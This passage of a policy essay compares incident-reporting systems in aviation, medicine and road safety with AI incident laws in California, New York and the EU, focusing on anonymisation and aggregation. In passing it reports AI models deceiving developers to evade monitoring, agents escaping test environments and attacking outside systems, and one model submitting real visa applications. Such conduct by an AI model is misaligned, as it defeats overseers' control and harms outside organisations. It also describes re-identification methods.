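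Readers can also work out an unpublished small number by subtracting the published figures from the total. If a developer with no cases left over from the previous year receives 40 reports, upholds 12 and rejects 22, the other six must still be open. Publishing these figures is safe for the company as a whole, but from a similar breakdown for a 12-person team, its manager could learn that a particular complaint was still under investigation. If only one or two reports fall into a category, the developer can merge it with another or combine several years.

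Adding noise at ε = 1 would leave a total of 40 reports accurate enough for most readers, but it would hide only whether any single report was filed. To hide everything that one person filed, the developer would also have to cap the number of reports per person, which it can't do if the channel is truly anonymous.

A small developer might receive only four reports in a year. It could publish a three-year total, or state "fewer than ten" each year that is true, including years with none. The second option is more up to date, but readers can't tell an unused channel from one that received nine reports.

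Descriptions of individual concerns are much riskier than any of these figures. NHS contractors must remove names, contact details and similar identifiers from written comments before employers see them. They can divide the comments by department only if there are at least nine in each group, and must make sure nobody can trace a comment to a group of fewer than ten staff. The experiments on interview transcripts showed how often ordinary phrases identify someone after names are removed, and a colleague may also recognise the writer's style or remember the argument. A developer should therefore leave descriptions out of its public statistics unless the reporter has read the exact wording and agreed to it.

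These limits hide some important warning signs. Five complaints from one 12-person safety team in a single quarter would be alarming, but the public would see only a company-wide total of 40 for the year. The developer's directors would see the cluster in their quarterly reports if the complaints fell under SB 53 and did not accuse the directors themselves. The Attorney General would see the cluster only if the employees also reported to the state.

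## How aviation, medicine and road safety publish incident reports

Aviation, medical and road-safety authorities have collected reports of failures for decades. Their main public databases publish single incidents, which a minimum count would withhold. Some rely on a neutral organisation to remove names, and on laws that limit how a report can be used against the person who filed it. Others name the product and withhold only the identity of the patient or driver.

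### NASA's reports from pilots

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misread an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned only its own pilots. In December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake, and their plane hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme the following May. But pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to regulate or punish anyone, to receive the reports and remove the names. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it works:

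1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends a report, with their name and contact details on a separate identification strip.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever is able to fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. Staff combine reports of the same event and choose which ones to analyse fully. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
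4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and deletes its own copy of the details.
5. Staff add the analysed report to a public database and destroy the original.

Once a report has gone through all five steps, NASA has no record of the reporter's identity that a court could demand or a hacker could steal. NASA goes further than the staff survey contractors described earlier, which hold identifiable answers but keep them from managers.

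NASA also removes company names, according to slides from NASA (2021). A public record typically gives the month, a six-hour period and the type of aircraft, followed by the reporter's own account. These accounts contain the kind of ordinary detail that language models have used to identify interviewees. An airline that recognised one of its flights could look up who was on duty.

NASA has long said that its Aviation Safety Reporting System has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed a report. This is NASA's own claim, and it would not cover cases where a chief pilot recognised a colleague from their report.

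The FAA also limits the damage if it does learn who made a mistake. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

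The returned strip provides that proof, so pilots have a selfish reason to report. The promise binds the FAA but not the pilot's employer.

The programme does not cover accidents or crimes. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passed reports of these to the authorities with names attached. Federal investigators examine serious accidents separately and publish their findings, including the airline's name. American aviation therefore keeps reports confidential mainly when a mistake did not end in an accident.

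By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned a beacon where pilots' and controllers' charts showed different turn directions for waiting aircraft. The FAA confirmed the error and arranged to correct the charts. A single report is enough for an alert like this, but with a minimum count of five, NASA would have had to wait for five reports.

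The reports are much less useful for measuring how often something goes wrong, because a count of voluntary reports doesn't show how many flights they came from or how many mistakes went unreported. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent. The pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the fall doesn't mean flying became that much safer.

### Pooled airline data and the European rules

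American airlines also share flight data and employees' reports through the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, and airlines can compare themselves with the industry without seeing a named rival's record. These comparisons need the rules for totals with few contributors, because only two or three participating airlines may fly a particular route.

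European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation workers to report certain kinds of incident, usually within 72 hours. Authorities must keep personal details out of their national databases. Employers may not punish staff for mistakes that the reports reveal, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

European law requires each member state to publish a yearly safety review with "aggregated and anonymised" information about the incidents reported. California's frontier AI law uses almost the same words. Neither law sets a minimum count. The European law also lets governments publish individual reports once they are anonymised.

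### Hospital reports that courts can't normally see

Patients can sue, which gives hospitals a further reason to keep quiet about mistakes. A 2005 US law therefore lets hospitals send error reports to *patient safety organisations*, which analyse reports from many hospitals. Courts can't normally order anyone to hand over material prepared for this purpose, though patients can still use their ordinary medical records. The law also forbids employers from punishing staff who report in good faith.

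Federal rules protect the identities of the provider and the reporter as well as the patient. Before a report can circulate freely, the organisation must remove the patient's identity under the usual health privacy rules. It must also hide the identities of the provider and the reporter in one of two ways. An expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, or staff can remove a fixed list of details, including names, most places smaller than a state, and every part of the incident's date except the year. Even after removing these details, the organisation can't release the report if it knows that someone could still identify the provider or reporter.

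Neither option requires a minimum number of similar incidents. The fixed list works because the United States has thousands of hospitals, so the state and year in a report usually match many of them. Removing the place and date would do much less to conceal an AI developer's identity.

In 2012 the patient safety organisation ECRI analysed 171 problems with health software that 36 facilities had reported over nine weeks. Recurring problems included data that failed to transfer between systems and entries made in the wrong patient's record. A single hospital might have dismissed each of these as a local mishap. The public learned that the problems recurred across facilities, but not which hospitals had them.

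But participation is voluntary. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that only 59 per cent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. The figures therefore can't show how common an error is nationally, or whether one hospital is safer than another.

### Devices and vaccines named in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Each report names the manufacturer and model but withholds the identity of the patient and, in most cases, of the hospital that reported the problem. An AI equivalent would name the developer and the model but withhold the identities of the user and the deployment.

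For years the FDA let some manufacturers report familiar problems in periodic summaries, which it kept out of MAUDE, its public database of medical device reports. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that MAUDE had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into a database the public couldn't see. The FDA then counted more than 41,000 stapler reports from 2011 to 2018, including 366 deaths. It ended the summary programme, released the old data and tightened its rules for staplers.

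The summaries saved paperwork and were not designed to protect privacy. But doctors who searched MAUDE had no way to know that it left out most of the reports, whereas blank cells in a safety table at least show readers that data is missing.

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also protects only the person. Anyone can report a health problem after a vaccination. The public file gives the vaccine, its manufacturer and often the batch, and the patient's age, sex, state and vaccination date. Many of these records are almost certainly unique, so they would fail the European regulators' draft test for record isolation, and a relative who knew the vaccination date might recognise one.

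In return, the public can see rare problems early. By July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine. Officials suspended its use that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Under a minimum count of 11, officials could have published the national total, but almost certainly not a breakdown by state or by days since vaccination. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the more recent example of reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination.

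Neither database can show how often a product causes harm, because many problems go unreported, publicity prompts more reports, and people often fall ill after vaccination for unrelated reasons. The 15 reports justified a suspension, but measuring the risk required separate studies.

### Crashes involving automated vehicles

The crash reporting order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the closest of these systems to AI incident reporting. It covers self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance, meaning software that steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. NHTSA issued the order in 2021, and the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. The agency is drafting a permanent rule.

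Dozens of named companies must report a crash if the driving software was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an inflated airbag or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. For self-driving cars, they must also report any crash that required a vehicle to be towed, and most other crashes that damaged property. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

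NHTSA publishes a separate row for each report, so it doesn't need a minimum count or limits on any company's share of a total. Each row names the company and the vehicle's make and model, according to the data's web page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The agency hides the day of the crash, the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and any personal information.

From June to December 2025, companies reported 517 crashes of self-driving cars and 787 of cars with driver assistance, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). By July 2026, the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Earlier reports had led it to investigate whether Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time. That investigation covered an estimated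 2.4 million cars, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

Readers can't use these numbers to rank the companies by safety, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later, when federal investigators called.

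The latest version of the order also makes trends harder to interpret. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* points out that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car needed towing. A fall in reports after June 2025 could reflect the new rule rather than safer software.

### What Tesla blacked out

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three details of a crash confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was designed for, and the written description of the crash. The agency tells companies to mark only the words that need protection, but it withholds whatever they mark until its chief counsel decides on the request.

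Tesla has used this option far more than other large carmakers. The trade news site Electrek, which has campaigned against the practice, found that Tesla withheld the description in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* also puts Tesla's share of all driver-assistance reports at about 85 per cent. If NHTSA had published only an industry total, a reader who took it as Tesla's count would have been just 18 per cent too high.

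The Washington Post sued NHTSA to obtain the hidden details. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla asked the judge to block their release, arguing that rivals could use them to assess how well each version of its software worked. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the court ruled the crash descriptions and the hardware and software versions confidential because their release would harm Tesla competitively. The court was not persuaded that the same applied to information about whether the car was in suitable conditions.

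Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but argues that what happened in a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. A few weeks after the ruling, Tesla published the descriptions of its robotaxis' crashes anyway, but kept blacking out its driver-assistance reports.

Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* shows how much those descriptions added to the count. In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In two others, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a construction barrier. A table showing only "17 crashes" would have made the driving software look worse than it was and hidden the problem with remote operators.

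### Identifying people from the redacted reports

The redactions hid Tesla's account of each crash but left enough detail to identify some of the people involved. Each driver-assistance report still gives the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed and time of day. Electrek's reporters converted the time to the local time zone and searched local news for a matching fatal crash, accepting a match only if no other crash that month fitted. By mid-October 2026 they had linked nine reports to crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. Most of these crashes had named victims. Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the investigation had since found three more.

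Sweeney used the same technique to find a governor's hospital record. Hiding the day of the crash did little to prevent a match, because few towns have two fatal Tesla crashes in a month and the report gives the exact time. Giving the time only as a six-hour period, as NASA does, would have made the reporters' checks less certain. Electrek lists only the reports it matched, so its investigation doesn't show what share of the reports anyone could match.

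The matches were valuable to the public. In one case, news reports had described the vehicle that killed a motorcyclist only as a sedan, and the federal data showed it was a Tesla with driver assistance switched on. Families may have welcomed this information, but NHTSA's privacy measures were supposed to prevent such matches.

### Which parties each system protects

| System | Hidden | Named | Main protection |
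|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | Reporter and airline | Aircraft type | Trusted intermediary and limited immunity |
| European aviation reviews | Reporter | Type of incident | Aggregation and limits on punishment |
| Patient safety organisations | Patient, reporter and hospital | Type of error | Trusted intermediary and legal privilege |
| FDA device database | Patient and usually the hospital | Manufacturer and model | Removal of names |
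| VAERS | Patient and reporter | Vaccine and manufacturer | Removal of names |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | People in the crash | Company and vehicle | Removal of personal details |

Only the European reviews rely mainly on aggregation. The systems that withhold company names depend on people volunteering information that nobody else has, while the three that name companies cover products that the public buys or encounters on the road. NHTSA and the FDA can also compel companies to report, so they don't need to offer secrecy.

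### Where the comparison with AI fails

NASA can conceal an airline's identity by leaving out its name, because many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports. Only a few developers make the most capable AI models, and their products differ. If a report describes an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test, people in the industry may recognize which developer was involved. An intermediary could still keep the employee who reported it anonymous, but could rarely promise the developer anonymity.

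Useful AI reports may also need more detail than a pilot's account. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's tools, permissions, memory, message history and component versions. Together, these details could identify one customer's installation even if the report named nobody. Some of the experts warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

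NASA's practice of destroying the original reports would be hard to copy in full for AI incidents. EU law requires companies to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even this may be too short to catch an attack that builds slowly. An intermediary could destroy its record of who reported an incident while the developer kept the technical logs, but those logs might show which employee looked up the incident just before the report arrived.

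The FAA's immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their certificates. AI researchers don't need a licence and usually have most to fear from their managers, so the hospital law, which forbids employers to punish people who report, is a better model for them. Companies that develop AI might report more near misses if regulators promised not to fine them for those incidents, but that promise would be dangerous if it also covered serious harm. The FAA avoids this danger by excluding accidents and deliberate violations from its immunity.

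Road crashes leave evidence that a company doesn't control, such as a wreck, a police report or a story in the local paper. Investigators used such evidence to find crashes that Ford had missed, and reporters used it to identify crashes that Tesla had redacted. Many AI incidents happen entirely on a developer's or customer's computers. The break-in at Hugging Face became public because the victim disclosed it, but if a model misbehaves inside its own developer's systems, outsiders might have nothing to compare with the official count.

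Ordinary users of AI products are more like vaccine recipients. There are millions of them, they can describe what happened, and a database could name the product while hiding the person. Dai and colleagues propose such public reporting systems, and found none in mainstream use for AI. In April 2025, users complained on social media that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and endorse dangerous ideas, and OpenAI reversed the update in about a week. But Dai and colleagues point out that social media works only for problems that many people notice and want to share.

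Developers could also supply the denominators that the older systems lack. They already count users and conversations, so they could publish the number of reports per million conversations for each product. Readers would still need to know how easy it was to file a report, because hiding the report button would reduce the number of reports and make a product look safer than it is.

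## Laws that require anonymised, aggregated AI incident reports

NHTSA's crash data identify the company and the vehicle. In California, by contrast, developers of the most powerful AI models report their worst incidents to the state in confidence, and the state summarises the reports once a year. New York and the European Union also require developers to report incidents, but their laws differ in who reads the reports and how much the public learns from them.

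### What California counts

SB 53, the law behind the employee reports described earlier, also added section 22757.13 to California's Business and Professions Code. The section applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, or have started to. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the full law, gives four kinds of critical safety incident:

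- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only category of critical safety incident that doesn't require harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reports that legislators narrowed some of the other categories to incidents that hurt someone, one of several changes they made to answer the bill's opponents. If a foreign government stole a model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not be a critical safety incident.

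The yearly total will therefore probably be small, and readers may already know about many of the incidents. An incident that kills people is likely to be in the news long before the state publishes its report. The state could tell the public the most about deception incidents, because the developer's own staff may be the only people who know about them. The developer also has the most discretion over these incidents, since it has to judge whether the risk has "materially increased".

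A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. The text of the section on Counsel Stack requires the reporting form to cover four items:

- the date of the incident
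- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

These items don't include the number of people harmed, the customer or the deployment, though the office can ask for more. Leaving dates aside, the office could use them to divide its figures by kind of incident and by whether the incident involved internal use, which makes eight cells for what may be a handful of incidents.

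### The yearly report

As with the employee reports, the public can't obtain the incident reports through a records request, but the office may pass them to lawmakers and other officials. Even those copies may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

From 1 January 2027 the office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Such reports are normally public, though the section doesn't separately require the office to post this one. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from including.

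The section prescribes no minimum count or method. Cal OES has opened a portal for confidential submissions, but the page describing it, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives neither a method for anonymising the reports nor any totals. In *Trust but Verify*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) list how to triage incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law, and expect those choices to shape California's management of AI risks for years.

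One of those choices is what to count. The office must review every report from a developer but can decide whether to review a report from the public, so the total could rise only because staff had time to read more of the public's reports. The office could also receive two reports of the same incident, one from the developer and one from a victim, and the developer may amend its report later. The office will have to merge these before counting.

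Readers may also be unable to tell what the office has left out. A developer that redacts the safety documents SB 53 makes it publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law puts no such duty on the office. If the yearly report doesn't mention stolen models, there may have been no qualifying thefts, or there may have been some that the office judged too sensitive to include.

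Large developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential and the yearly report covers only incidents, so the law provides for no public statistics about the summaries.

### Whether "anonymized" covers the developer

The law doesn't specify whose identity the office must hide. If "anonymized" refers only to people, as in European data protection law, the office could publish each developer's name next to its number of incidents. If the word also covers companies, the office must also keep readers from identifying developers.

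There are arguments for and against reading the law as requiring the office to conceal developers' identities. The form doesn't have to include the name of any person harmed, so the developer may be the only party in many reports whose identity needs hiding. But the law protects trade secrets and cybersecurity separately, and doesn't list a developer's identity among the things the office's report must leave out. Those exclusions would matter less if the office already had to conceal every developer.

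Suppose the office reviews three incidents in its first year, all involving deception. Two happened during internal use at one developer, and the third happened at another developer.

| What the office publishes | What the public learns | What insiders can add |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 11 incidents" | Not even whether there were any | Very little |
| "3 incidents" | The number, but not the kind | The developer with one incident learns that others had two |
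| "3 cases of deception, 2 during internal use" | How the models failed, but not whose they were | People who have heard about a case may recognise it |
| The same, with both developers named | Whose models failed | Possibly who was involved |

The second and third versions would probably satisfy the law under either reading, though the third might let rivals guess a developer's identity. The first version is the safest but is useless to anyone who wants to know whether models are deceiving their developers.

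### Two existing rules for small numbers

California's Health and Human Services Agency already has a more precise rule for health data. Under its Data De-Identification Guidelines, a table passes an early check if every count is at least 11 and comes from a population of more than 20,000. If a table fails, staff score it by how small the counts are and how finely it divides people by characteristics such as age, sex and place, and they can still publish it if the score is low enough. The population test addresses the problem of the 12-person safety team.

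These guidelines don't bind the Office of Emergency Services, and they are meant to protect patients rather than companies. No table of frontier developers will have a population of 20,000. A strict minimum of 11 would also hide almost everything. If California averaged four independent incidents a year, the total would reach 11 less than once in 300 years. But the office could borrow the idea of scoring. A statewide total for a whole year contains so little detail that publishing even a count of 3 should be fairly safe, while a table by month and type of incident would be much riskier.

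Federal law has another approach, which is to publish ranges. Under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company that receives secret national security requests for its customers' data may publish how many it received, but only in bands. The bands are narrower if the company gives less detail:

| What the company reports | Width of band | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|
| Several separate kinds of request, every six months | 1,000 | 0–999 |
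| Fewer kinds of request, every six months | 500 | 0–499 |
| All requests combined, every six months | 250 | 0–249 |
| All requests combined, once a year | 100 | 0–99 |

Every scale starts at zero, so a company that has received nothing publishes the same band as one that has received 80 requests in a year. This is deliberate, because the government doesn't want surveillance targets to learn which services it has never approached. Twitter sued for permission to publish exact figures and lost in a federal appeals court in 2023.

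For critical safety incidents, the office would need far narrower bands, such as "none", "1–4" and "5–9". A separate "none" band would show whether any incident had happened, which is what the public most needs to know. The federal rule is still a good model in one respect, because legislators fixed and published the bands in advance, so nobody can accuse a company of choosing a range to make itself look better. California's office could also fix and publish its bands before it knows its first total.

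### How the November 2026 proposals would change the figures

In September 2026, California's Governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations' systems (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026). The state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones, to those that developers must report.

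The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The first yearly report will therefore almost certainly use the current definition.

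A wider definition would make the statistics more useful. The Governor's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. With 40 incidents instead of three, the office could separate a few broad types and still have several incidents in each. But the incidents might come from only three or four developers, so a total could easily meet a minimum of 11 and still fail the p% rule because one developer accounted for most of them.

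The change would also make new totals incomparable with earlier ones. A rise from three incidents to 40 would reflect the new definition rather than an increase in the danger from AI. For the first year or two, the office could publish the total under both definitions.

Even a wider law might miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang (*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026) argue that smaller models and the agents built from them urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its computing threshold, so the state's total might not include an attack by such a worm.

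### New York, the European Union and Washington

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and issue yearly reports.

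Because the two states' laws are similar, most large developers will have to report the same incident in both states, which creates a new risk of differencing. If New York published a count of four incidents for a year and California three, readers could infer that one incident qualified in only one state. If one state divided the same few incidents by type and the other by quarter, readers could also combine the two tables. To prevent this, the two offices would have to agree on their categories before either publishes.

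One of the EU's two separate reporting duties is Article 73 of its AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A security breach that causes none of the listed harms doesn't count. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but Pustozerova and colleagues explain that later amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 73 may therefore produce few reports before those dates.

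Article 55 of the same Act covers the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how their developers can comply, and its Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. Developers report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Reports under Article 73 normally go to national authorities, but they go to the AI Office if the same company made both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it.

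Neither European duty requires the authorities to publish incident statistics. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while California decided that the incident fell below its threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The EU therefore had a report that it didn't have to summarise, while California, which has a duty to summarise reports, had no mandatory report of the incident. The public learned about this and other recent incidents from companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. GovAI also criticises the European system for not requiring developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

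Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, then put a senior defence official in charge of designing the US government's own reporting process.

| System | Who receives reports | Time limit | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority if lives are at risk | Yearly anonymised, aggregated report |
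| New York | State authorities | 72 hours | Yearly reports from the new office |
| EU, Article 73 | National authorities or the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No required statistics |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No required statistics |
| US government | Federal officials | "Immediately" | Not yet settled |

Federal incident rules could leave gaps in California's figures. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules or guidance that are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then meet California's incident rules by declaring that it will follow the federal ones, even if those don't involve reporting to California. If the office designated such rules and several developers switched, California's total would fall without any improvement in safety. The office could fill the gap by asking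 the federal government for the incidents, or disclose it by stating how many developers its total covers.

### Broad categories and planted reports

In September 2026 Pustozerova and colleagues proposed that standard incident reports replace narrative text with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. A report might record "unauthorised use of a tool" and "financial harm" instead of describing how an agent emptied a particular company's account. They cite VERIS, a common vocabulary for recording security incidents, as an example. Their proposal would suit California well, because the form collects descriptions that the office can't safely publish but could sort into categories.

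The proposal has an acknowledged trade-off in how narrow to make its categories. If they are too narrow, a rare combination can identify someone, or else suppression or noise will remove it. If they are too broad, they hide the differences that would help other developers prevent the same failure. No category can both describe a new kind of incident accurately and contain many other incidents.

Pustozerova and colleagues therefore suggest different levels of access, with the public seeing less than investigators trying to reproduce an incident or a court deciding who was liable. They also distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose, because the logs needed to reconstruct an incident can contain trade secrets and personal data.

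Publishing only totals doesn't fully protect confidentiality. Someone who knows the publication rules could file carefully chosen reports and use the published totals to work out details of a competitor's incident. California's portal is open to the public, so a rival could report invented incidents to get around a minimum count, as a manager could in an employee channel. The office that runs the portal can prevent this by counting a public report only after confirming that the incident happened. This would delay the counting of some real incidents, but a few weeks' delay hardly matters in a yearly report.

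They also describe an attacker who breaks into a company's system purely to force it to file a report, hoping the report will disclose something confidential. Detailed public reports on each incident would give such an attacker more incentive than a yearly total, which would be little reward for the effort.

### The dispute over naming developers

Anonymity is harder to justify for developers than for people. A company has no personal privacy, and a hospital choosing between models needs to know which ones have failed, not how often models fail across the industry. SB 53 already makes developers publish safety information under their own names whenever they release a new frontier model. Anonymous totals are also unfair to developers with no incidents, because readers may suspect every developer.

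Some developers have identified themselves voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one online. An anonymous table would have shown one incident, or perhaps 20, and other developers could not have learned from it that a broken test page can send an agent to a live government website.

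The main objection is that exposure makes companies less willing to report. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, where concerns about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting. Developers in California must report, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking the law, but the penalty only helps if the state can find out about unreported incidents. A developer worried about bad publicity could decide that a case of deception did not materially increase the risk, and outsiders might never know.

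GovAI recommends trial safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. Under a safe harbour, a state could promise not to fine a developer for a prompt report but still publish its name. That may not be enough if developers fear publicity more than fines. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but a public record of its models escaping control could drive customers away.

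Naming developers can also punish those that look hardest for problems. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, other developers soon identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Until then, a public table would have shown no such incidents for those developers. The numbers would be fairer if the state also published how each developer searches for incidents and how much of its models' activity it monitors.

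Security is a stronger reason for temporary secrecy than for permanent anonymity. If the state announced that a particular model had evaded its developer's monitoring, attackers would know which model to study. But that danger shrinks once the developer has fixed the weakness, and the state could then name the model. The yearly schedule already delays the publication of most incidents, though a December incident might still be too recent for a January report.

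The state would lose less by naming developers when other people can see the incident. A death or a large attack leaves victims and evidence, so a developer would struggle to hide it, and an anonymous total protects little that the press won't uncover. A promise of anonymity is more useful for escapes from testing environments, which California may add to its definition of an incident, because the developer may be the only witness. California's current law applies anonymity mainly to incidents with visible harm, where the case for naming developers is strongest.

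Naming a developer can also expose an employee who reported an incident through California's public portal. If a developer that filed no report finds its name in the state's table, its managers will know that someone else reported the incident. If the incident happened inside the company, they will suspect their own staff. The office could reduce this risk by withholding the source of its information and requiring the developer to investigate and file its own report before the incident enters the table.
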